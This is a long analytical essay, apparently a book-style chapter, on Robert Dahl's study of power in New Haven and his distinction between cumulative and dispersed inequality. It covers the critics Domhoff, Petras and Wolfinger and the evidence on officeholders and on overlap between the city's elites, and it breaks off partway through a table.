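# Cumulative and dispersed inequalities: Dahl's New Haven and the question of AI

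## What Dahl asked about New Haven and what he meant by cumulative inequality

Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) is a study of political power in New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl, a political scientist at Yale University, opens the book by asking who actually governs where nearly every adult may vote but some people have far more knowledge, wealth, social position and access to officials than others. He concluded that by the 1950s no single group governed the city. Before about 1840, a small set of established families had held wealth, education, social standing and public office together, a pattern Dahl called cumulative inequality. A century later the city was still very unequal, but different people led in money, social standing and popularity with voters. Dahl called this dispersed inequality.

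The sociologist G. William Domhoff, in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, rates Dahl's book as the best and most important study of its kind, though he gathered new evidence in the 1970s and 1990s to argue against it. Their disagreement centres on the distinction between cumulative and dispersed inequalities. This distinction can also frame a present worry about artificial intelligence, that whoever controls the most capable systems might come to lead in money, information and political access at once.

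New Haven was a democracy by everyday standards. Most adults could vote, and a fairly high proportion did. Two parties ran rival slates, and fraud amounted to little more than occasional tampering with absentee ballots. But people had much less equal shares of the other resources that help a person influence voters or officials. Dahl reports on page 4 that in 1957 the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one in 1,600 of the city's taxpayers, held nearly a third of the assessed value of all its real property.

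Most of the fifty were companies: sixteen manufacturers, nine retail and wholesale businesses, six utilities and five banks. The United Illuminating Company had the largest assessment, at $22 million. Yale ranked only tenth, with $3.6 million, because much of its property was tax-exempt. A few individuals stood out on the list, including John Day Jackson, who owned and published both of the city's newspapers.

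Income and schooling varied widely too. The median family had about $2,700 a year in 1949; one family in forty had $10,000 or more, and over one in five had less than $1,000. About one adult in six had gone to college, but the share ran from nearly half in one ward to one in thirty in another. (Some of these contrasts need care, as Dahl knew. On paper the First Ward was the poorest in the city, with half its families below $700 a year, but three-quarters of its residents were Yale students.)

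These numbers leave Dahl's question open. A company cannot vote or run for mayor, so its property is a political asset only for the people who direct it, and a ward average doesn't describe any one resident. More importantly, each figure measures a single advantage. The property rolls show that a few owners had a great deal of property, but not whether the same people also had the best connections, the most publicity or the most votes. Jackson, with his real estate and two newspapers, plainly had more than one advantage, and the answer to Dahl's question depends largely on how many people in New Haven were like him.

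### The theory that an elite governs

In his first chapter, Dahl reviews earlier accounts of how democracy works among unequal citizens. Some writers held that competing parties govern with the voters' consent, others that interest groups do. A tradition going back to Machiavelli held that skilful leaders bend parties and groups to their own ends. Writers who had watched the rise of modern dictatorship feared a rootless mass and the demagogues who cater to it. Dahl was most concerned to test an account more familiar in studies of American cities, that a social and economic elite runs things behind a democratic façade.

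Dahl grants that this view is "highly persuasive". If money, status, knowledge and publicity all help a person get his way, and a few people have most of them, those few will probably get their way most of the time. Robert and Helen Lynd had described Muncie, Indiana, in roughly these terms in their two *Middletown* books of 1929 and 1937. Floyd Hunter's *Community Power Structure* (1953) placed power in Atlanta in the hands of a fairly small number of corporate leaders. C. Wright Mills extended the argument to the whole country in *The Power Elite* (1956), describing an interlocking group of the corporate rich, political insiders and military chiefs at the top of American society.

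Dahl does not name Mills in his opening survey of theories, but he had already criticized Mills and Hunter in a 1958 article. Domhoff recounts that Dahl called it a "remarkable and indeed astounding fact" that neither man had seriously examined an array of specific cases to test his main hypothesis. Nelson Polsby, who wrote the companion volume to Dahl's book, divided the elite theory into five propositions in order to reject them. John Manley (1983) lists these propositions in *Neo-Pluralism*. They include the claims that a single "power elite" rules locally, that it rules in its own interest, and that social conflict runs between the upper and lower classes.

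These propositions go beyond cumulative inequality. Suppose that the richest families in a town also have the best schooling, the highest standing and all the public offices. Inequality there is cumulative, but if the families quarrel bitterly over policy, no single elite rules in a common interest. Cumulative inequality only makes rule by an elite easier and more likely.

Hunter and Mills also claimed somewhat less than their opponents sometimes suggested. Mills argued that the power elite makes whatever decisions of national consequence are made, but not that it controls the course of history. He placed ordinary legislative battles at what he called the middle levels of power. A study of school policy and slum clearance in a city of modest size can do little to confirm or refute this theory. Dahl's evidence bears far more directly on the work of the Lynds and Hunter, who had written about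 cities.

New Haven's old ruling families had governed openly, from the mayor's office, the pulpit and the college. By the 1950s mayors and party chairmen rarely came from the ranks of wealth and high society, so anyone who still held the elite theory had to say that the wealthy governed covertly, through private talks in clubs, homes and offices. Dahl found this peculiar, though he allowed that it might be true of some cities. He worried that if a theorist answered every failure to find a ruling group by supposing there was a better hidden one, no investigation could ever count against the theory.

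### Cumulative and dispersed inequality

A political resource is anything, such as money, that a person can use to influence other people's political choices. Dahl's lists include property, social standing, knowledge, publicity, legitimacy, public office, and control over religious and educational institutions. Votes and spare time also count. People use other resources to win public office, which then gives them legal authority and jobs to hand out, and they can use these to gain more resources.

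On page 7 of *Who Governs?* Dahl asks whether inequalities in these resources are "cumulative" or "noncumulative", and he gives his answer in chapter 7. Inequality is cumulative when a person who is much better off than another in one resource, such as wealth, is usually better off in almost every other. It is dispersed, or noncumulative, when people hold each resource very unequally but different people lead in different ones.

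The table illustrates the difference with an invented town of four people and three resources. Each number is the percentage of the town's money a person has, of its votes they can count on, or of its publicity they can command.

| Person | Cumulative: money | Cumulative: votes | Cumulative: publicity | Dispersed: money | Dispersed: votes | Dispersed: publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 5 |
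| Baker | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 60 |
| Costa | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 25 |
| Doyle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |

Every column contains the same four numbers: 60, 25, 10 and 5. Any measure of inequality therefore gives the same result for money in both versions of the town, and likewise for votes and for publicity. Yet the politics would be very different. In the cumulative version, Adams has more of each resource than the other three put together and can ignore them. In the dispersed version, Adams is just as rich but needs Costa's help to win an election and Baker's to reach the public.

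Doyle leads in nothing in either version. Inequalities can be dispersed without everyone having a fair share of something, and Dahl did not claim otherwise. "Industrial society dispersed, it did not eradicate political inequality", he writes on page 85. He adds on the next page that New Haven was very far from an oligarchy but also a long way from the political equality that most Americans professed to believe in.

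The example is tidier than any real town. Dahl's definitions depend on the words "usually" and "tend", and he attaches no number to either. If a third of New Haven's richest people also belonged to its best society, two readers could agree on every fact about the city and still disagree about whether that was a lot of overlap. In the example, the three resources are also equally useful and fixed in place. If Adams could buy publicity and use it to win votes, the inequalities in the dispersed version of the town would not stay dispersed for long.

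Whether dispersion counts as progress depends on the starting point. Dahl compares New Haven with the farming society that Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of American democracy, described in the 1830s, where resources were more nearly equal than they had ever been in the civilised world. If that society is the starting point, industry concentrated political resources. But New Haven started with a small ruling class of old families who held a whole set of advantages. Industry broke up that set, as self-made manufacturers and later politicians from immigrant families took public office.

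Dahl called the result a pluralist system, meaning one in which many different sets of leaders dominate, each with its own combination of resources. Pluralism in this sense is a claim about leaders, so it is compatible with a large number of citizens taking little part and having little say. Dahl wrote that the end of elite rule in New Haven had not brought rule by the people. Two decades later, Manley reported serious doubts, even within the pluralist school, about how well the theory could explain American politics, and strong doubts about how it related to equality and distributive justice.

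In chapter 12, Dahl gives his best reason why it should matter to Doyle whether one person leads in everything or three people lead in one thing each. It concerns how leaders can influence everyone else's opinions. If the leaders in every field of policy are the same people, or come from the same class and want the same things, they can pool their resources to persuade or coerce the public, and citizens have few other places to learn that an alternative exists. If leaders differ from field to field, disagree, and seek public support against one another, citizens hear more than one side, and one group of leaders can partly counter the pressure that another applies.

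For this argument to hold, inequalities must be dispersed, and leaders must also disagree and take their disagreements to the public. If Adams, Baker and Costa settled everything in private, Doyle would be little better off than before. Dahl saw this, and listed how far leaders agree on their aims and what social strata they come from as separate questions.

### How Dahl studied the city

Between 1957 and 1959, Dahl and his assistants held long interviews with nearly fifty people who had taken an active part in city decisions, surveyed voters, and traced how particular decisions came about. They concentrated on three issue-areas, or fields of public decisions: party nominations, which settle who can run for office under a party's name; public education; and urban redevelopment, the huge rebuilding programme then under way.

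Within each issue-area, Dahl looked for the people who had successfully initiated or vetoed a policy. These decision leaders had direct influence, and he found few of them. Most citizens had little or no direct influence, but Dahl credited them with moderate indirect influence, because elected leaders constantly consider what voters want, or what they imagine voters want, when choosing policies. This is reasonable but hard to test. Dahl points out that leaders also shape what voters want, and he doubted that anyone could separate the two effects with direct evidence. His findings about direct influence are therefore more reliable than his suggestions about indirect influence.

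Dahl deliberately broke with Hunter and Mills by following decisions. Mills had relied mainly on positional evidence, which shows who holds which office or post. If bankers were one per cent of a city's population but held thirty per cent of the seats on its public boards, a researcher using this evidence might infer that bankers are powerful. Hunter had asked well-placed people in Atlanta whom they thought most powerful, which critics named the reputational method. Dahl wanted decisional evidence, which shows who prevailed when people disagreed about what to do or proposed something new. Domhoff sums up the three approaches as "who sits", "who stands out" and "who wins".

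Pluralists objected to positional evidence because a person's background and office don't show how that person will decide or whether they will prevail. A mayor from a rich family may raise taxes on the rich. A banker may sit on a board that decides nothing, or sit on an important one and lose every vote. This is a good objection to treating a list of officeholders as proof of who rules.

Such lists still have some value. People at the top of large organisations command money and staff, know things that their subordinates do not, and can reward allies and punish critics. Hunter and Mills started from these advantages, which very likely affect who gets what. Decisional evidence also has a gap, because researchers can study only the matters that somebody brought up for decision. If nobody makes a proposal because everyone knows that the largest employers would block it, the record will contain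 no defeat.

The methods have sometimes agreed. According to Domhoff, later studies of Atlanta that used both reputational and decisional evidence supported Hunter's findings, and in Dallas all three methods led to the same conclusion. Pluralists replied that Southern cities were unusual and again cited New Haven. Domhoff is a party to this dispute, and evidence from Atlanta and Dallas cannot settle what was true of New Haven. Still, if he is right about those two cities, tracing decisions does not automatically produce a pluralist result, and Dahl's method alone cannot explain his findings in New Haven.

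Dahl's own case needs both positional and decisional evidence. Cumulative inequality is a claim about who holds what, so the natural test is how often the same people held the offices, the fortunes and the places in high society. Dahl checked this using records of the city's officeholders since the eighteenth century and lists of its social and business elites. But even if these groups rarely overlapped, the wealthy could still get what they wanted from officials of modest background, so Dahl also had to look at the decisions.

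## How public office passed from patricians to manufacturers to immigrant politicians

Dahl's record of New Haven's officeholders begins in 1784, when the town became a city and elected its first mayor. He divides it into three periods. Until 1842 nearly every important office belonged to the established families he calls patricians. Self-made manufacturers, whom he calls "entrepreneurs", took over for the rest of the century. After 1900 office went mostly to men from immigrant, working-class families. Dahl named them "ex-plebes", after the common people of ancient Rome, adding the "ex" because most of them had left the working class by the time they reached high office.

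Pages 85 and 86 of *Who Governs?* describe which resources each group brought together. In outline:

| Period | Who held office | What they combined with it | What they mostly lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1784–1842 | Patricians | Wealth, social standing, education, leading posts in the church | Very little |
| 1842–1900 | Manufacturers | Wealth, control of the large firms | The highest social standing and education |
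| After 1900 | Ex-plebes | Popularity with voters, legal authority, city jobs to hand out | Great wealth and social standing |

### The patricians

In Connecticut, the alliance of Congregational ministers, Federalist politicians and leading families was known as the Standing Order. The state officially supported the Congregational church until a new constitution ended that support in 1818. In New Haven the same small group supplied the church's leading members, the prominent lawyers and the men who ran Yale.

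The career of Elizur Goodrich illustrates how a patrician who lost one post could get others through his friends. Shortly before leaving office in 1801, President John Adams made Goodrich the collector of customs for the port. Thomas Jefferson promptly replaced him with Samuel Bishop, who belonged to the opposing party but was hardly an outsider, since he was already the mayor, the town clerk and a judge. *Who Governs?* recounts that merchants who claimed to represent more than seven-eighths of the port protested Goodrich's removal. Yale soon made Goodrich a professor of law, and in 1803 he became mayor, an office he held for nineteen years.

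The voting rules also helped keep the same families in office. In 1784 a property qualification limited the vote to 343 of about 600 adult men, or 57 per cent. That was a wide electorate for the eighteenth century, so the qualification alone can't explain why those families kept winning. The way people voted probably mattered more. In the annual election of the twelve members of Connecticut's upper house, voters could use a paper ballot for the approved nominees, but a man who preferred somebody else had to say so in public. In 1801 the state assembly passed the Stand-Up Law, which made voters rise or raise a hand when choosing nominees. A shopkeeper who backed a Jeffersonian did so in front of his minister, his creditors and his customers. Some opponents handed in blank ballots in protest.

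Open voting made conversion, the use of one resource to obtain another, very easy, because a landlord or creditor who could see how a man voted could reward or punish him for it. After Connecticut introduced the secret ballot in 1826, wealth and a high place in the church still earned a man respect but gave him much less power over individual voters.

James Petras (1970), in *Aseptic Neutrality*, a long attack on Dahl's book, doubts that there was an oligarchy. He points out that the city had six Federalist mayors and six from the opposing Democratic-Republican and Democratic parties between 1793 and 1839. Congregationalists made up only 26 per cent of the population in 1787. The first mayor, Roger Sherman, was a farmer's son who had worked as a shoemaker. Petras concludes that early New Haven was the pluralist society, since it had real party conflict and fairly equal citizens, and that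 Dahl has the history backwards.

Petras's argument is hard to accept in full. His count of mayors gives a man who served for one year the same weight as Goodrich, who served for nineteen. A church that had a quarter of the people and the official support of the state is a good example of an unequal political resource. Sherman had made shoes, but by 1784 he had signed the Declaration of Independence and was among the best-known men in Connecticut, so his career mainly shows that a gifted newcomer could join the elite. Petras himself writes, eight pages before his conclusion, that the early town meeting was the instrument of a "ruling class oligarchy".

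He finds two real weaknesses in Dahl's argument. Dahl gives no figures for the mayors' relative wealth, although his claim about this period depends on it. The party conflict was also genuine, since Goodrich and Bishop were on opposite sides despite having similar advantages. Dahl's evidence therefore supports the claim that advantages were cumulative in this period better than it supports his further claim, on page 86, that "one cohesive set of leaders" dominated the city.

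### The manufacturers

The second period began with Philip Galpin's election as mayor in 1842. New Haven was becoming an industrial city, known for clocks, carriages, locks and guns, and the men who made money from these goods began to win public office. Chauncey Jerome, a blacksmith's son, grew rich by mass-producing cheap brass clocks and became mayor in 1854. His company failed soon afterwards and he died poor. James English started as a carpenter's apprentice, did well in lumber and clocks, and became a congressman, governor and United States senator.

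None of these men needed an old family or a Yale degree to get ahead. The patricians kept their social standing and education, and many moved into banking and the professions, but they no longer had the largest fortunes or the mayor's office. In Dahl's phrase, the entrepreneurs "drove a wedge" into a once unified elite.

The change from patricians to manufacturers only partly dispersed political resources. Money and office, arguably the two most useful resources on Dahl's list, stayed together. In 1854 a worker in Jerome's clock factory had his employer as mayor. For him the change had dispersed very little, even if the best families in town considered Jerome an upstart. By Dahl's definition, this middle period lies somewhere between cumulative and dispersed inequality, and the important break, between wealth and office, came only with the ex-plebes.

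Manufacturers also had practical reasons for wanting office. Petras argues that firms were local, government was decentralized, and a friendly city administration could help an employer expand and deal with trade unions. Workers formed their own unions, political clubs and parties, and Petras complains that Dahl does not say how officeholders responded to them. The complaint is reasonable, since a list of mayors' occupations doesn't show which side a mayor took in a strike.

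### Immigrant votes and city jobs

Irish and German immigrants came in large numbers from the 1840s, followed later in the century by Italians and by Russians, most of them Jews. They had little money or social standing, but the men could vote once naturalized, and they tended to live near one another.

New Haven elected its aldermen, the members of the city council, by ward, so immigrant politicians whose supporters were concentrated in a few wards could win office long before they could win the whole city. Suppose a city has ten wards of equal size and an immigrant group has an eighth of the voters. The group cannot elect a mayor by itself, but if its members are divided evenly between two of the wards, they are five-eighths of the voters in each and can choose both aldermen. In 1899 Cornelius Driscoll, an Irish-born lawyer, became mayor, and Dahl treats the aldermen of 1900 as evidence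 that the ex-plebes had reached the council as well.

Once in office, ex-plebe politicians used city jobs to reward their supporters. A 1933 survey found that the Irish made up 13 per cent of the sampled families in New Haven but held almost half of the jobs in city government, a gap that sampling error is unlikely to explain. For Irish families with few openings in business, work as a policeman, clerk or teacher was a way into the middle class, so a poor group's votes eventually raised the incomes of some of its members.

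The Irish were much less generous to those who came after them. They mostly voted Democratic and held the best positions in that party, so Italian politicians had more opportunities among the Republicans. In 1945 the Republican William Celentano, an undertaker and the son of an Italian fruit peddler, defeated John Murphy, an Irish Democrat who had been mayor since the early 1930s. Irish and Italian labourers supported different parties despite having similar economic interests. Dahl took this, along with the failure of socialist parties in a city full of factory workers, as evidence that ethnic politics was not simply class politics.

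Murphy had been a business agent for the cigar workers' union and, according to Petras, was the only mayor in the ex-plebe period who represented organized labour. Law was the most common occupation among mayors, as it had been in patrician times, and Petras argues that office had merely passed from one part of the middle class to another. He is right that the poor did not take over city hall, but Dahl never claimed that they had, so Petras's evidence fits Dahl's argument better than he allows. A lawyer or undertaker from an Irish or Italian neighbourhood had far less money than the owner of a large factory and could still beat him in an election, which is what dispersed inequality requires.

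### Three stages of assimilation

Dahl expected the ex-plebes' advantage to fade. In chapter 4 of *Who Governs?* he calls ethnic politics a transitional phenomenon and describes three stages that each immigrant group passes through.

At first nearly everyone in the group is a worker. They have similar needs and tend to vote alike, but few have the education or contacts to run for important offices, so they depend on politicians from groups that arrived earlier. In the middle stage some of them become shopkeepers, lawyers and clerks, and the group produces its own candidates. These candidates still appeal to common ancestry, but they need outside support to win and must please both the labourers and the new middle class. By the final stage members of the group are spread through all levels of income and occupation. They disagree with one another as much as with anyone else, and a candidate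 who shares their ancestry has little to offer them. Dahl writes that ethnic politics is "often embarrassing or meaningless" to the better-off members.

Time's *The New Melting Pot* reports Dahl's rough dates for when immigrant groups reached this last stage: the Germans by 1920, the Irish by 1930, the Russians by 1940 and the Italians by 1950. Black residents had not reached it.

These dates fit the officeholders fairly well. Celentano won in 1945, near the end of the Italians' middle stage, when they had enough successful businessmen and professionals to supply a serious candidate and still enough solidarity to turn out for him. The Irish fit less well, because they still held almost half the city government jobs three years after they had supposedly reached the final stage. This may only mean that people keep their jobs for decades, but it suggests that a group's hold on office can outlast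 the poverty that helped create it.

Politicians who can no longer rely on ancestry must offer voters something else. Dahl distinguishes divisible benefits, such as jobs and contracts, which go to one person at a time, from indivisible ones, such as better roads or a rebuilt downtown, which go to a whole neighbourhood or city. He thought indivisible benefits would gradually prevail. In chapter 5 he describes the "new men" of the 1950s, politicians and professional administrators whose main resources were skill and a programme that appealed across ethnic lines. Richard Lee, a former Yale employee who had already lost more than one race for mayor, won in 1953 on a promise to redevelop the city. His large victory in 1955 persuaded other politicians that voters wanted redevelopment.

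### Did ethnic voting fade?

Dahl's colleagues were soon unsure about the last stage. Raymond Wolfinger, who had taken part in the New Haven research, drew on it in *The Development and Persistence of Ethnic Voting* (1965). He pointed out that national origin still mattered a great deal to many voters fifty years after mass immigration had ended, and he found strong ethnic voting in the second and third generations. He argued that ethnic loyalty counts most when a member of the group runs for a major office, and that a group can't usually produce such a candidate until it has a middle class. On this account, a group's success strengthens ethnic voting, at least for a while, whereas Dahl had expected success to weaken it.

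Michael Parenti (1967) noticed that Dahl was ambivalent. Dahl wrote that ethnic factors had persisted in New Haven "with astonishing tenacity", but also that the strength of ethnic ties "surely must recede". In a passage reproduced in the university textbook *Ethnic Dynamics in American Society*, Parenti considered whether those who care least about their ethnic group move to the suburbs as they prosper, while the prosperous people who stay in the city are often the most attached to it. The group as a whole might then be assimilating even if its members who vote in city elections are not. But Parenti suspected a simpler answer. People could adopt American habits and enter better occupations and still marry, worship and make friends within the group. In that case, the assimilation Dahl described hadn't happened yet, and it was unsurprising that they still voted together.

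Dahl's prediction about timing therefore looks doubtful, but his argument about resources holds up fairly well. If ethnic voting persisted, politicians from immigrant families kept an advantage that rich manufacturers could not easily buy. Wealth and office would then stay in different hands for longer than Dahl's theory of assimilation implies.

The history of Black residents is a more serious problem. Black people lived in New Haven well before the Irish and Italians arrived, so if time in the city were enough, they should have been among the first to pass through the stages. Dahl's dates put them last. Dennis Wrong also had to make an exception of them when he summarized the book's account of assimilation in *Democracy's Power Structure* (1962), a generally admiring review.

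Part of the reason is the vote, the one resource with which Dahl's immigrants started. Connecticut's constitution of 1818 limited the vote to white men, and Black men could not vote there until the Fifteenth Amendment took effect in 1870. An Irishman who arrived in the 1840s and became a citizen could vote years before a Black neighbour whose family had lived in the city for generations. Later stages also depend on employers who will hire a group's educated children and landlords who will rent to them, which votes do not guarantee. Dahl's theory describes groups that gradually gained these opportunities, but it does not explain why every group should gain them. For Black residents, disadvantages in income, housing and office tended to go together, so inequality could be dispersed among New Haven's leaders and still be cumulative for people at the bottom.

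### What a list of officeholders can prove

The evidence for all three periods is mainly about who held which positions, and Dahl did not accept such evidence as proof of who governed in the 1950s. By that standard, an undertaker's election as mayor doesn't show that bankers have stopped ruling, any more than a banker's seat on a public board shows that they rule.

Holding office is much stronger evidence of power for the patricians than for the ex-plebes. When one small group fills the mayor's office, the courts, the pulpit and the college, few organized rivals are left who could be getting their way instead. Such a monopoly is good, though not perfect, evidence of power, but giving up a position is much weaker evidence that a group has lost power. A rich family that gives up the mayor's office may have been beaten, or it may have lost interest or found that it could get what it wanted by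 calling officials.

Petras thinks local office went to people of modest background because it had become less valuable. Once manufacturers sold to the whole country and ran plants in several states, a city council could do little for them, and authority over the economy was moving to Washington and to corporate headquarters. In his view, ambitious businessmen left local politics to the ex-plebes, who used it to get ahead.

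Petras compares New Haven with Muncie, the Indiana city that the Lynds had studied. Two leading families had fought over Muncie's politics in the 1890s and early 1900s. The Lynds thought that by the 1930s the mayor, the judge and the councilmen were no longer dominant figures and that businessmen had taken much of their prestige. Men of lower standing had entered politics there too, although Muncie had nothing like New Haven's mixture of immigrant groups. Petras concludes that some cause other than immigration was at work in both cities.

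Wrong makes a related but milder point. He calls Dahl's book more a study of municipal government than a full analysis of power in the community. Private firms make many decisions that greatly affect a city, such as where to build a factory and when to close one, and someone who controls the mayor's office might have no say in them.

How much this weakens Dahl's argument depends on what he is trying to prove. If he only wants to show that wealth and office no longer went together, a list of officeholders is the right evidence, and it shows that after 1900 the mayor was rarely one of the city's major employers. Petras's argument concerns how much the office mattered, and he surely exaggerates in treating it as trivial, at least for the 1950s. Wrong, who shared some of Petras's doubts, thought that if one had to name a single person who governed New Haven, it would be Mayor Lee.

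### The same change in other cities

Counts from two Midwestern cities allow a better test of why business leaders gave up office. Robert Schulze, a sociologist, studied a small industrial city he called Cibola, about thirty miles from a metropolis. He identified its "economic dominants", the people at the top of its most important businesses, for each period since 1823 and counted how many had ever held public office. Donald Clelland's *Economic Dominance and Community Power in a Middle-Sized City* (1960) repeats the count for Lansing, Michigan, a state capital of about 100,000 people where General Motors was the largest manufacturer. Clelland and the sociologist William Form later published the results, calling Lansing "Wheelsburg".

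| Period | Lansing: economic dominants in public office | Cibola: economic dominants in public office |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1860 | not studied | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| 1860–1900 | 32 of 44 (73%) | 17 of 21 (81%) |
| 1900–1940 | 20 of 80 (25%) | 12 of 43 (28%) |
| After 1940 | 10 of 73 (14%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |

The drop after 1900 is very similar in the two cities, and it came at about the time New Haven's manufacturers were giving way to the ex-plebes. To check whether the percentages fell only because there were more business leaders to count, Clelland raised his standard until about twenty people remained in each period. The share of these top dominants in office still fell, from 58 per cent in 1880–1900 to 14 per cent in 1900–1920. Offices had not become scarce either, since Lansing had added new ones in every period.

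Schulze thought that business leaders withdrew as the local economy became part of a larger one. Cibola's firms began to supply a few big manufacturers elsewhere, and the overlapping directorships that had tied local businessmen together disappeared. National corporations also opened branch plants, whose executives had little reason to run for alderman because their careers depended on a distant head office.

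Absentee ownership is a plausible explanation for the 1940s and 1950s, but it came too late to explain the original decline in business leaders holding public office. Lansing grew fastest between 1900 and 1920, on the success of locally owned plants, and outside corporations became important there only from the late 1930s. By then its business leaders had been largely absent from public office for a generation. In Cibola, too, the giant outside plant arrived only with the Second World War. Selling to distant customers may have mattered earlier, as Petras suggests, and running a much larger firm may have left less time for council meetings. Whatever the cause, it seems to have affected cities with quite different populations. Immigrant votes explain very well who replaced the manufacturers in New Haven, but they explain less completely why the manufacturers left.

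Schulze and Clelland also asked whether leaving office meant losing influence, and found that the answer differed between their cities. In Cibola, only two of the seventeen current economic dominants were among the "public leaders", the people whom heads of local associations named as most influential. Middle-class businessmen and professionals ran the city's affairs. Schulze thought this was not entirely healthy, because the corporations could still block proposals they disliked, and the new leaders struggled to solve serious problems without their support.

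In Lansing the economic dominants had withdrawn from public office even more, but many were still among the public leaders. Clelland found them among the most influential people in settling the issues he studied. Local government was less central there, and much happened through private organizations such as the hospital board and the charities. A history of Lansing based on its officeholders would greatly understate the power of its business leaders.

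Clelland's evidence on influence also has faults. He relied on 24 prominent people who described issues of their own choosing, and half of their accounts concerned a fund-raising drive for a hospital, which hardly anyone opposed. Rich people's influence in raising money is unsurprising. Clelland acknowledged most of this, and remarked that many of his issues were really "projects". His comparison still shows that nearly the same record of withdrawal from office can go with quite different amounts of influence. Dahl's data on mayors and aldermen therefore can't show by themselves whether New Haven after 1900 was more like Cibola or Lansing.

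Historians can sometimes find out who held power by tracing old decisions. In *Power and Society* (1982), David Hammack did this for New York, studying the choice of mayoral candidates, the enlargement of the city in 1898, the centralization of the schools and the planning of the first subway. He found several wealthy groups that competed with one another and increasingly had to bargain with party politicians and with organizations of much poorer people. This is much closer to Dahl's picture than to Hunter's. Yet the Chamber of Commerce, a body of leading merchants, did much to shape the subway plan while professional politicians were taking over the nominations for mayor.

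## How far the city's social and business elites were the same people

Few of New Haven's mayors after 1900 had either wealth or high social standing, but wealth and standing might still have belonged to the same people. If the split between manufacturers and patricians had lasted into the 1950s, the business leaders and the leading families should have been mostly different people. But a century was long enough for rich newcomers to marry into old families and join their clubs. Politicians of modest background would then have faced a single upper class with both advantages.

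In chapter 6 of *Who Governs?*, Dahl compared lists of 231 Social Notables and 238 Economic Notables and found only 24 names on both. He concluded that the two elites were largely separate. Domhoff later rebuilt both lists and concluded the opposite.

### How Dahl built his lists

Dahl defined the Social Notables as the families that attended a debutante ball at the New Haven Lawn Club in 1951, 1958 or 1959. At these balls, prominent families formally introduced their daughters to society. New Haven's high society drew up the guest lists, so Dahl did not have to judge for himself who belonged. But this method left out any prominent family that stayed away because it disliked dances.

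The Economic Notables were individuals. Domhoff, in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, sets out the four ways a person could qualify:

- as president or board chairman of a corporation whose property in the city had one of the fifty highest assessments in any year from 1953 to 1957;
- as the owner, alone or in a group, of city property with an assessed value of $250,000 or more in those years;
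- as a director of at least three sizeable firms, meaning firms with property assessed at $250,000 or more, manufacturers with fifty or more employees, or retailers with twenty-five or more;
- as a director of any New Haven bank.

A footnote in *Who Governs?* reports that assessments in 1957 averaged 49.2 per cent of sale prices. The property threshold, an assessment of $250,000, therefore meant land and buildings worth about $508,000, or nearly 190 times what the median New Haven family had earned in 1949.

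None of the four criteria covers stocks and bonds. An heiress living on dividends could be one of the richest people in the city without being an Economic Notable, unless she also owned a lot of real estate or sat on a bank's board. People like her were probably more common in old society families than elsewhere. Dahl's lists may therefore understate how often wealth and social standing went together, even if they are accurate about business leadership.

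### Ten per cent overlap and 44 times chance

Twenty-four people were on both lists. They made up 10.4 per cent of the 231 Social Notables, 10.1 per cent of the 238 Economic Notables, and 5.4 per cent of the 445 different people on the two lists combined.

In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, Wolfinger (1971) used these figures against critics of Dahl who, he complained, habitually treated the two groups as identical. The groups were not identical, but they shared far more names than chance would produce.

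Suppose New Haven had 100,000 adults and the two kinds of notability had nothing to do with each other. The 238 Economic Notables would be 0.238 per cent of adults, and the same percentage of the 231 Social Notables would be on the business list too:

231 × 238 / 100,000 = 0.55

Chance would thus give less than one shared name. Dahl found 24, which is about 44 times as many.

This result doesn't depend much on the round figure of 100,000. For chance to produce 24 shared names, the population would have to be about 2,300. Wolfinger notes that only about a third of the Notables lived in New Haven itself, so the true population included the suburbs and was, if anything, larger than 100,000. A larger population would make the number of shared names expected by chance even smaller.

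A more serious complication is that Dahl counted families on one list and individuals on the other. If each of the 231 families had two adults who might have become Economic Notables, chance would produce 1.1 shared names, and the actual 24 would be about 22 times as many. Hardly any women held such positions, so the higher multiple is probably nearer the truth, but the association is very strong either way.

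The two lists were mostly separate. Most business leaders were not in the social elite, but they were far more likely to be in it than ordinary residents were. Dahl's own numbers therefore show a strong association between business success and social standing, though readers can easily take the low percentage to mean that the two had little to do with each other.

The percentage is also a weak test of cumulative inequality, because Dahl's definition compares one person with another. If we compare a bank director with a machinist in a gun factory, about nine times in ten neither man's family had been to the ball, so we cannot tell from the guest lists which man had the higher standing. Almost anyone in New Haven would have said the bank director. The 24 names therefore show that people at the top of business were not usually at the very top of society, but most of them may still have had high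 standing.

### Three clubs and a network of directors

Domhoff used private club memberships to measure social standing more broadly. He borrowed the idea from August Hollingshead and Fredrick Redlich's 1958 study of social class and mental illness in New Haven. They thought club memberships were the most accurate guide to a family's class, because people in the area ranked the clubs by the prestige of their members. Domhoff complains, with some justice, that Dahl almost completely ignored their study.

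Domhoff counted people as upper class if they belonged to at least one of three clubs: the Lawn Club, with about 500 local members; the New Haven Country Club, a suburban golf club with about 650; and the Graduate Club, a downtown men's club with a little over 400. After allowing for overlapping memberships, he arrived at roughly 1,350 families, or about 0.8 per cent of the population of New Haven County.

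Domhoff supports this choice partly by citing what he calls a large overlap among the clubs. The Lawn Club and the Graduate Club had 113 members in common, more than a fifth of each club's membership. But the Country Club and the Graduate Club shared only 56, under 9 per cent of the Country Club's members and about 14 per cent of the Graduate Club's. This is close to the overlap Dahl found between his two lists. Dahl took an overlap of this size as evidence of two separate elites, while Domhoff took it as evidence of a single upper class. Both readings are possible because an overlap of 10 per cent is far from complete but much larger than chance would produce.

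The guest lists for the balls better support using the clubs to identify the social elite. Domhoff obtained the lists for 1958 and 1959, which contained 198 couples or individuals, and found that 70 per cent of them belonged to at least one of the three clubs. The clubs therefore included most of the people Dahl had counted, along with a much larger number he had not.

For the business elite, Domhoff replaced Dahl's criteria with a network. He started from the 25 directors of the First New Haven National Bank, which had half of all the commercial bank assets in the city, and looked for other large companies with which they shared directors. He included companies with at least $1 million in assets and law firms with four or more partners. The network took in all five such law firms and 54 of the companies. (His main account says that there were 60 such companies in all. A supplement, also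 called *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven*, says 69, so the network covered either 90 or 78 per cent of them.)

The supplement counts 416 people in the network. Once Domhoff had set aside the 97 who lived in Hartford, New York and other places outside the New Haven area, 319 local directors and law partners remained, all of them men. He compared these men, and Dahl's own Economic Notables, with the membership of the three clubs:

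| Group | Number | In at least one club |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl's Economic Notables | 238 | 43% |
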